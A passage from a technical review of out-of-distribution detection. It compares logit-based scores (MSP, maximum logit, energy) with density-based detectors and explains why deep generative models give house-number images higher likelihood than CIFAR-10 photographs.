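Unknown classes also invalidate a result in Chow's 1970 paper, which calculates the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. The result would otherwise let an operator estimate the error rate without checking any answers. If a tenth of the inputs come from the wide unknown class, the calculation gives an error rate of about 0.5%, but the real rate is 10.4%.

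Even on known classes, Chow's rule depends on accurate class probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Three scores from one set of logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, applied Chow's quantity to a different task. They used the largest class probability, now usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), to detect inputs from outside the training distribution:

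MSP(x) = max_k p(y=k|x).

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit without turning it into a probability:

MaxLogit(x) = max_k f_k(x).

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(f_k(x)/T).

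T is a temperature, which they recommend setting to 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detection score is −E(x). With T = 1, this score is never lower than the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log K, where K is the number of known classes.

The table shows all three scores for a network that has learned aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

| Logits (aeroplane, cat, truck) | MSP | MaxLogit | Negative energy |
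|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 1 | 0.94 | 5 | 5.07 |
| 9, 10, 3 | 0.73 | 10 | 10.31 |
| −2, 1, −3 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.07 |

For the first input, the exponentials of the logits are 7.4, 148.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The MSP is 148.4/158.5 and the negative energy is log 158.5. The second input has strong logits for two classes, so it is less familiar than the first by MSP but more familiar by maximum logit and negative energy. The third has the same class probabilities as the first, but its maximum logit and negative energy are lower by 4.

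Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the MSP works badly when there are many similar classes. A photograph of a dog may get moderate probabilities for several breeds, which makes its MSP low even though the network was trained on thousands of such dogs. The maximum logit can still be high for that photograph.

Liu and colleagues give a related argument for energy. With T = 1,

log MSP(x) = MaxLogit(x) + E(x).

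Known inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit but a lower energy, and these differences partly cancel in the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In one example, a known input (a CIFAR-10 photograph) and an unknown one (a picture of a house number) had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

### How well the scores do on benchmarks

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is misleading as a measure of confidence but useful for ranking inputs. Their MNIST network gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, and the AUROC for separating the two was 0.90. They also tested text classifiers on topics left out of training, which is closer to the problem of unknown classes. The AUROC was 0.75 with five of 20 newsgroups left out, 0.92 with two of eight Reuters subjects left out, and 0.95 with 12 of 52 Reuters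 subjects left out.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the maximum logit did much better than the MSP for networks with many classes. On a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, using the maximum logit instead of the MSP raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from artificial images, such as computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. Photographs of 69 other kinds of scene are a better test of whether a score detects new classes. On these, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, and the FPR95 was 88% with the MSP and 89% with the maximum logit.

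Energy also had mixed results. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six other image datasets, and replacing the MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the FPR95 fell from 80% to 74%, so the detector still accepted about three-quarters of the unknown images.

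The best choice also depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the three scores on a ResNet-50d, a MobileNetV3 and a Swin Transformer, and their ranking varied by architecture. Although the appeal of these scores was that they needed no examples of unknown inputs, someone choosing among them for a new network needs such examples to compare them.

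### Changing the scores without changing the classifier

Why should the size of a logit indicate anything about whether an input is familiar? Ordinary training gives no direct reason. Take any function c(x) and add its value to every logit. The softmax becomes

exp(f_k(x) + c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) + c(x)) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),

because the factor exp(c(x)) cancels. Every class probability stays the same, and so does the training loss −log p(y|x). But the maximum logit and the negative energy both change by c(x). Since c can be any function of the input, it can make these scores rank inputs in any order at all. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) gives short proofs for the case where c is a constant.

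The two-Gaussian example shows how much can depend on c(x). Here are two versions of the best possible classifier for its known classes, with their AUROCs for detecting the wide unknown class.

| Logits (left class, right class) | Negative energy at 0 | At 2 | At 10 | AUROC of energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2x, 2x | 0.69 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.04 |
| −2x − x²/2 − 3.61, 2x − x²/2 − 3.61 | −2.92 | −1.61 | −33.61 | 0.97 |

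Both versions give identical class probabilities for every input, so they have the same loss on any training data. The second version's logits are the logarithms of p(x|k)p(k), which makes its negative energy equal to log p(x). The first version's negative energy grows with the input's distance from zero.

This is a problem for the claim by Liu and colleagues that energy is provably aligned with the density of the inputs. An energy function defines a density proportional to exp(−E(x)) if the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs is finite, but training on class labels does not make this the density of the training data. In the first version above, the integral is infinite, so no such density exists.

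Their supporting argument is that training lowers the energy of known inputs. For a single example, a training step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p(y|x) and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. If the step acts on the logits directly and the correct class already has a probability above one half, the energy falls. But the increase equals the total of the decreases, so the sum of the logits does not change. The fall in energy therefore depends on where training started, and the loss would not penalize a later shift in the opposite direction.

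Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove a related result about the biases, the constants that the last layer adds to the logits. They analysed features of fixed length and gave each class equal weight in the loss. Minimising the softmax loss makes all the biases equal, but their common value can be any number. If training instead uses a separate binary (yes-or-no) loss for each class, only one value is optimal.

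The yes-or-no loss removes the problem on training inputs because it gives each class its own probability, which changes if the class's logit shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues used networks trained with this loss for photographs with several labels, and tested them on 20 classes absent from training. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on both datasets they tried. However, the loss constrains the logits only where there are training examples.

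Other researchers have tried to control the shift directly. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes NODE-SAFE, which limits, during training, how much the sum of the logits varies between inputs. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on known data before computing the energy, without changing the network. This corrects for classes whose logits are always high, but it can't remove a shift that varies from input to input.

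### Confidence far from the training data

The shift does not affect the MSP, which depends only on class probabilities. But those probabilities can be extreme where the network had no training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input:

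f(x) = Vx + a,

where each row of the matrix V belongs to one class. The theorem requires that no region has a V with two identical rows. Then for almost every input x, there is a class k such that

p(y=k|αx) → 1 as α → ∞.

This happens because there are only finitely many regions, so an input αx moving away from the origin as α grows eventually enters one and stays in it. From then on, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. The rows differ, so in almost every direction one class's logit has the largest slope. Its lead over the others grows linearly with α, and its softmax probability approaches one.

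The result covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak for a normally trained network. They also note that raising the softmax temperature doesn't help, because it divides the lead by a constant and the lead still grows without limit. A reject option based on low confidence fails for the same reason.

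Not every classifier is highly confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all these points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Neither network has any data there, so the difference in confidence comes from the form of the two functions.

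The theorem is a limited argument against the MSP. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so images cannot be infinitely far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. It also excludes networks with smooth activation functions, because these networks are not linear in any region. Its guarantee covers only the MSP. If every class's logit had a negative slope in some direction, the maximum logit would fall in that direction even as the MSP approached one.

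### Unknown classes that share the learned features

Unknown classes close to the training data can also be hard to detect. Li and colleagues' network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, but its features barely distinguished dogs from cats. Logit scores can't solve this, because the network computes its logits from the same features. If a dog and a cat have identical features, they also have identical logits and therefore identical scores.

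Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect on confidence with a smaller network trained only on cars and trucks. It classified many pictures of dogs as trucks, and the MSPs for dogs and for real trucks overlapped almost completely. The dogs were clearly visible, so poor image quality was not the cause.

To measure how often this happens in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of four networks trained on ImageNet, to separate known images from unknown ones. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from labelled examples of the unknown images, which a real detector would not have. The unknown images came from three datasets: ImageNet-OOD (ImageNet-style photographs of classes outside the usual thousand), iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), and Textures.

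The oracle could not cleanly separate known images from the harder unknown ones, and Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was more than five points even with the largest network they tried. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since the oracle is linear and can miss differences that a more flexible classifier would detect. But a detector trained without the unknown classes is unlikely to detect those differences either.

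A second part of the error arises because the features that can separate known from unknown images are mixed with many that can't. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the most useful combinations depended on the unknown data, and those that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Combining feature and logit scores helped on Textures for some networks, but didn't consistently help on the other two datasets.

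### Ambiguous images mistaken for unknown ones

The logit scores also reject inputs that they should accept. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. A softmax classifier should divide its probability between the correct labels, and Chow's rule would correctly reject such an image as ambiguous. But the image comes from the training distribution, so an operator who takes the rejection as a sign of a new class will be wrong.

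Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with images from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC of the logit scores was only about 0.6. To test for the opposite mistake, they used striped patterns from Textures, which resemble no ImageNet class as a whole. The networks were about as confident on the stripes as on known images, and every logit score performed close to chance.

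They then measured the FPR95 of 14 networks on all three unknown datasets. It averaged 66.5% for the MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy. The table gives the figures for ResNet-50.

| Unknown images | FPR95 with MSP | FPR95 with maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 80% |
| iNaturalist | 70% | 70% |
| Textures | 66% | 54% |

Using the maximum logit improves detection of textures but slightly worsens detection of new classes of ordinary photographs. The Places365 results had the same pattern, which suggests that the maximum logit mostly helps detect images that look very different from the known ones.

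Li and colleagues also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a dataset of sentences based on image captions, its FPR95 was at least 95% for every score. This is weaker evidence about unknown classes than the image results because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data (entailment, contradiction and neutral). It is therefore a case of covariate shift, and a good classifier arguably should accept most of it.

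### Uncertainty about the network's parameters

A common response is that a single network's probabilities are the wrong kind of uncertainty to use. They can't separate an image that is ambiguous from one that the network has too little experience to judge. Bayesian methods and ensembles try to measure the second kind by using many plausible settings of the parameters θ in place of one. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

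H(E_θ[p(y|x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y|x, θ))] + I(y; θ).

H is entropy, E_θ is an average over the parameter settings, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the setting. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is all epistemic if half of the settings are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "aeroplane", and all aleatoric if every setting gives each of the two classes a probability of one half.

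Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unknown classes because it is still uncertainty about which known label to assign. It seems suited to the task because different parameter settings may disagree about inputs unlike the training data, but it shrinks as data from the known classes accumulate. With unlimited data, only one parameter setting remains plausible and epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input, even though unknown classes are as common as before.

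One experiment tested this with a Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed ImageNet network, trained to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As training data for these three classes increased, detection of unknown classes got worse and approached the performance of a single ordinary classifier.

The experiment is convincing for a linear layer, because enough data determines its few parameters and therefore its output on every input. A large network may behave differently. Many settings of its parameters could agree on all inputs from the known classes but disagree elsewhere, so some epistemic uncertainty could remain even with unlimited data. That uncertainty would be high for a given unknown class only if the settings happened to disagree strongly on inputs from that class.

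### When unknown classes activate fewer features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis offers an explanation for why the scores work as often as they do despite these objections. They propose that the maximum logit detects the absence of familiar features, not anything new in the image. A network trained on birds and trains has features that respond to wings, beaks, rails and so on. A sofa activates few of these, so even the largest logit is low.

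They found this pattern in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those six classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four activated about six. To check that the missing activity came from the objects rather than their backgrounds, they trained another network to recognise eight kinds of object in photographs and blurred the object in each picture to identify the features that respond to it. For photographs of seven other kinds of object, weaker activity in those features accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit.

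The hypothesis also suggests an answer to the shift argument. Training could in principle produce any c(x), but networks start with small weights, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps them small. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, the weights from each feature to the classes summed to almost exactly zero. The average logit therefore stays about the same for every input, so the network has little freedom to shift all the logits together by an arbitrary amount.

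Fixing the average in this way has a consequence that weakens the case for energy and the maximum logit. If the logits average zero, then

f_k(x) = log p(y=k|x) − (1/K) Σⱼ log p(y=j|x),

so both scores are functions of the class probabilities and contain no further information about the input. They can still rank inputs differently from the MSP, because they also count strong evidence against the remaining classes. For example, logits of 5, 5 and −10 give an MSP of 0.5 and a maximum logit of 5, while logits of 2, −1 and −1 give 0.91 and 2. In Dietterich and Guyer's own tests on five datasets, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than the MSP every time, but only by 0.005 to 0.033.

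If the hypothesis is right, a network with more specialised features should detect unknown classes better. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others, then tested both on ten classes neither had seen. They computed the maximum logit over the original ten classes only. The AUROC was 0.76 for the first network and 0.89 for the second.

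The hypothesis also predicts failures. A known object that is partly hidden should look unfamiliar because some of its features are missing. In the blurring test, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when the objects in the known photographs were blurred. An unknown class that closely resembles a known one should look familiar, as the dogs did. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap". In a photograph that contains both a known and an unknown object, the known one can activate enough features to keep the maximum logit high, so the detector accepts the image and misses the unknown object. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately, which would help only if the locating system can find objects of unknown classes.

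## The view that unknown classes are inputs of low probability density

A detector can rely on a second model's estimate of the input density p(x) instead of on logits. It rejects inputs for which the estimate is too low, and the classifier does not change.

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) addresses the difficulty of showing that a trained neural network will stay reliable in routine industrial use. Bishop identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors. He related an input's novelty to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated his measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

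The reasoning is that a classifier learns p(y|x) from training examples near x. Where p(x) is low, there were few such examples, so the output depends mostly on how the network extrapolates. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) write Bishop's rule as accepting x when p(x) > λ. The threshold λ might be the density that 95% of known inputs exceed.

But an unknown class can also lie where training data are plentiful, such as at 2.5 in the two-Gaussian example. Using density to detect unknown classes therefore requires a further assumption about where they lie.

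### When a density threshold is the best rule

The simplest such assumption is that unknown inputs are spread evenly, so that q(x) equals a constant c wherever inputs can occur. The formula for P(unknown|x) then becomes

P(unknown|x) = 1 / (1 + (1−π)p(x)/(πc)).

Only p(x) varies from input to input, so ranking inputs by low density is the same as ranking them by their probability of being unknown, whatever the values of π and c. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits this argument to Bishop. If the classifier should reject an input whenever it is more likely to be unknown than known, the threshold is

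p(x) < πc/(1−π).

For the wide unknown class in the two-Gaussian example, c is 0.01 and π is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.0011. The rule rejects inputs more than 5.2 from zero, which include about 90% of unknown inputs and 0.06% of known ones. A wrong guess about π does little harm here, because the boundary would move only from 5.2 to 5.9 if the true share of unknown inputs were 1% instead of 10%.

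When q is not constant, the rule has to compare the two densities:

p(x)/q(x) < π/(1−π).

For the narrow unknown class, this means rejecting only inputs between about 2.37 and 2.64, where known inputs are also common. No threshold on p(x) can produce that rule. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* makes the same point about single inputs, but adds that many such inputs together can be detected, because unlabelled data will be more concentrated there than the known classes alone would make it.

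Density gives the best ranking when q is constant, and also whenever q(x)/p(x) depends only on p(x) and falls as p(x) rises. For example, if known inputs follow N(0, 1) and unknown ones follow N(0, 2²), density gives the best possible ranking, with an AUROC of 0.70. If the unknown inputs instead follow N(0, 0.5²), they are concentrated near the mean, where p is highest, so density gives the reverse of the best order and the AUROC is 0.30.

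Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) proved a more general result in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They measured the density h(x) of the known data relative to a reference distribution μ, which plays the role of q. If known data make up a share 1/(1+ρ) of a mixture with samples of μ, the best possible classifier for separating the two assigns to the known data exactly the inputs with h(x) > ρ. They point out that many popular density methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform.

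### An early test on antenna faults

Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, made the assumption about q explicit. He worked on the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. His neural network classified sensor readings as normal or as one of three common faults, but thousands of rarer faults were possible. He added an "unknown" state, took q to be flat over a bounded range of sensor features, and applied Bayes' rule. He estimated p(x) with a mixture of ten Gaussians.

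In a test on an antenna in California, the system assigned some readings between the eighth and tenth minutes to the unknown state. These looked like false alarms until a later inspection of the sensor data showed large disturbances of unknown origin. The network without the density model also signalled a problem, but it classified the disturbances as a known fault. A generative model alone detected unknown states about as well as the combined system, but was significantly worse at distinguishing the known states.

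Smyth also left known faults out of training and then presented them to the system, which classified them as unknown every time. Still, he called the choice of q "basically ill-posed". A wider range for the flat density means a smaller c, so the system accepts more inputs. Setting a threshold on p(x) directly avoids specifying q, but he considered that choice problematic too.

His density model used only two of the twelve available features, because generative models typically need far more data as the number of features grows. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features, with three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels.

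### How newer models compute the density of an image

Deep generative models seemed to remove this obstacle. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN computes the likelihood of an image pixel by pixel, just as the text models did token by token. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from a hidden code, and its likelihood has to be approximated. A normalising flow computes its likelihood exactly, like an autoregressive model, but in a different way. It learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same size, and it assumes that z follows a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of the image is then

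log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second part, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches the space around x. If x is a single number and f doubles distances, an interval of width 0.1 around x becomes one of width 0.2 around z. Both intervals contain the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

For thousands of variables, the determinant in the volume term would be expensive to compute for an arbitrary f. Flows avoid this with coupling layers. A layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

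z_a = exp(s(b)) · a + t(b), z_b = b,

where s and t are neural networks. Since b passes through unchanged, the layer can be inverted by computing s(b) and t(b) again and undoing the scaling and the shift. The volume term is just the sum of the outputs of s. For example, take a = 3 and b = 1, with s(1) = log 2 and t(1) = −5. Then z = (1, 1), which has a log density of −2.838 under a standard Gaussian. Adding the volume term of 0.693 gives log p(x) = −2.145.

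A flow stacks many of these layers and mixes the variables between them, so that no variable passes through every layer unchanged. Training adjusts the networks to raise the average log-likelihood of the training images.

These models made it possible to apply Bishop's rule to whole photographs, and a panel at a 2017 machine-learning workshop suggested doing so. It was natural to expect a good model of CIFAR-10 to assign low likelihoods to pictures of anything else.

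### House numbers that were more likely than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found the opposite. Their main model was a small version of Glow, a flow designed for images. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN's house numbers. They trained another on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits.

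They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Lower figures mean higher likelihoods. A model that treated all 256 possible values of every pixel as equally likely would score 8.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
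| Unknown images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Image with every pixel the same | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the unknown images than to their own training images. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images was 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, a typical house number therefore got about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. A detector that rejected low likelihoods would do worse than guessing.

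The model was reasonably good. It scored 3.46 on CIFAR-10, close to the full-sized Glow's 3.35, and it gave random pixels a very low likelihood. Of these cases, random pixels are also the closest to the constant q for which a density threshold is optimal.

The same thing happened with other data and models. A Glow trained on CelebA's photographs of faces gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, than to ImageNet. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same behaviour in Real NVP (an earlier flow), and in a PixelCNN and a VAE on both original pairs of datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training.

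Swapping the datasets reversed the result. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to Fashion-MNIST than to MNIST. A likelihood threshold can therefore appear to work well or badly on the same two datasets, depending on which one supplies the known classes.

On SVHN test images, the Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension, against 2.389 for the one trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers thus have a high likelihood under both models, but it is about 1,020 bits per image higher under the SVHN model. The CIFAR-10 model's likelihood alone leaves out this difference. The ratio q(x)/p(x) would use it, but computing the ratio requires a model of the unknown class.

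### Ruling out the volume term

A possible explanation lies in the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was so much higher for SVHN that the total was higher too.

This made the volume term a likely cause, especially because training rewards a flow for being sensitive to small changes in its input. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a constant-volume version of Glow. Its coupling layers shift their inputs but do not scale them, so the volume term is the same for every image and cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

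### Predicting the result from means and variances

The constant-volume flow is also simple enough for an approximate analysis. Let L(x) be the log-likelihood that the trained model assigns to an image x, and let p and q now be the distributions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. SVHN has the higher average log-likelihood if E_q[L(x)] − E_p[L(x)] is positive.

The analysis starts by approximating L near some point x₀ with a quadratic function:

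L(x) ≈ L(x₀) + gᵀ(x−x₀) + ½(x−x₀)ᵀH(x−x₀),

where g is the gradient of L at x₀ and H is its matrix of second derivatives. Averaging this over each dataset and subtracting gives

E_q[L(x)] − E_p[L(x)] ≈ gᵀ(μ_q − μ_p) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)].

Here μ is the mean image of a dataset, Σ is its covariance matrix measured around x₀, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Nalisnick and colleagues then assumed that both datasets have the same mean and chose it as x₀, which removes the first term. The actual means are similar. They differ by less than 38 on the 256-level pixel scale at every position, and all of SVHN's means lie within the range of CIFAR-10's. The rest of the expression depends on how the variances differ and how L curves.

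For a constant-volume flow, the curvature comes only from the Gaussian part, whose logarithm is −‖z‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. It curves downwards in every direction, so images that vary more around the mean have lower average log-likelihoods. With some further simplifications, the difference becomes

−(1/(2σ²)) Σ_c α_c² (V_{q,c} − V_{p,c}),

where c runs over the three colour channels, α_c depends on the weights that mix the channels, and V_c is the variance in channel c added up over all 1,024 pixel positions. These summed variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Putting them in gives

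(1/(2σ²)) (12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²).

The squared terms cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher average log-likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 whatever weights the model learns, unless every α_c is zero. Replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave distribution, such as the Laplace, would not change the sign of the difference. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

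This is the high-dimensional form of the case where N(0, 0.5²) lies inside N(0, 1), and having many dimensions makes the problem much worse. SVHN's total variance is about 18% smaller than CIFAR-10's. If each image were a single Gaussian number with that difference in variance, the AUROC of the density score would be 0.47, close to guessing. If each image were 3,072 independent numbers of this kind, the AUROC would be nearly zero. Real pixels are far from independent, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how small differences in variance can add up across dimensions.

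The analysis also explains the asymmetry. When SVHN is the training data, the variances swap in the formula and the difference becomes negative, so CIFAR-10 should have the lower likelihood. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets, which fits the finding that SVHN and both CIFAR datasets had higher likelihoods than ImageNet under the model trained on ImageNet. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the effect of variance directly by moving pixel values towards mid-grey. This raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

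However, they go too far in concluding that the result would hold for any constant-volume Glow. The derivation ignores correlations between pixels and treats the shifts in the coupling layers as if they did not depend on the image. Correlations alone can reverse the result. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 in the known data, but variance 0.5 and no correlation in the unknown data. A Gaussian model fitted to the known data, which a constant-volume flow can represent, gives the unknown data an average log-likelihood about 24 lower than the known data, because neighbouring pixels differ much more in the unknown data. The variances therefore explain these experiments well, but the explanation does not hold in general, and other researchers have proposed different causes.

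### What the likelihood result leaves open

The experiments refute the idea that an input must resemble the training data if a good image model gives it a high likelihood. They do not contradict the proof that density thresholds are optimal when q is constant, because house numbers are not spread evenly over all possible pixel values.

It is also unclear whether detection fails because the models estimate density poorly or because density itself is unsuitable for the task. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the failure may reflect a fundamental limitation of likelihoods in high dimensions, and Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model could not guarantee detection.

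Other statistics from the same models may still work. The SVHN likelihoods were unusually high for a model trained on CIFAR-10, so a test that rejected unusually high values as well as low ones could flag many SVHN images. It would miss unknown images whose likelihoods matched those of known ones. Choi and Jang, who independently found the same problem with Glow in 2018, proposed a different statistic computed from an ensemble of generative models.

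Density can also be estimated from a classifier's features instead of from pixels. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* fits a diffusion model to the features of a ResNet-18 classifier and uses it to compute likelihoods. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.933, slightly better than the 0.917 of the maximum logit. With ImageNet-200 as the known data, the AUROC for near-OOD images was only 0.522, against 0.829 for the maximum logit.

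The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. A single Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.709, which suggests that the diffusion model fitted them poorly. But a better density model could not recover distinctions that the features lack, such as the one between cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' network.

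## Why likelihood fails, and what the proposed repairs assume

Researchers have two main explanations for why a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training photographs. One is that models may estimate density badly for images unlike the training data, in which case better models should solve the problem. The other is that even the exact density would be an unreliable guide to unknown inputs, so detectors would need a different score.

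### Errors in the estimated density

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the failure to what flows learn. A flow trained on pictures of clothing learns how neighbouring pixels relate to each other and how to turn images into latent vectors, neither of which is specific to clothing.

Coupling layers make this kind of learning easy. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes them as masking part of the image and predicting it from the rest. In the formula z_a = exp(s(b))·a + t(b), where a is the masked part and b is the rest, the shift t(b) can cancel the part of a that is predictable from b. If little remains, the layer can use a large scale s(b), which raises the volume term and therefore the likelihood. In a constant-volume flow, good predictions instead leave values of z near zero, where the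 Gaussian density is highest. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a layer that predicts pixels from their neighbours also works on unfamiliar images, and works best on smooth ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues changed the coupling layers to make the flow rely more on what an image shows, and detection improved. This change did not affect the true density of the training data, so at least part of the failure comes from the model. They also found that properties that help a flow generate realistic images can make detection worse.

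Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures in general to models estimating the density incorrectly. According to Le Lan and Dinh, this conclusion depends on the assumption that known and unknown inputs never overlap. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could be a house number, the true density at a house number is zero, and a model that assigns it a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption, because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data would make the density positive everywhere. Their objection is weak for this pair of datasets, because with so little noise the density at a typical house number would still be far lower than at a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

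Zhang and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which unknown distributions matter. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof for a detector that uses a single score. If different inputs can have the same score, moving probability between them turns the known distribution into an unknown one with exactly the same distribution of scores. Every threshold then rejects the same share of known and unknown inputs.

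In the two-Gaussian example, the density p(x) is the same at x and −x. Suppose all unknown inputs are positive, with density q(x) = 2p(x) for x above zero. The density score then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while a score that only checks whether x is positive reaches 0.75. The density score already uses the true density, so correcting the model's errors would not help.

### Density depends on how inputs are encoded

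Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input counts as an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded. Classification already satisfies this principle. An invertible change of file format does not change the correct label for a picture of a cat, and the best classifier for the old format has an exact equivalent for the new one.

Density does not satisfy the principle. By the same change of variables that flows use, re-encoding x as z = f(x) with an invertible function f gives the density

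p_Z(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

It falls where f spreads inputs apart and rises where f pushes them together.

In the two-Gaussian example, let f be the cumulative distribution of the known data,

F(x) = ½Φ(x+2) + ½Φ(x−2),

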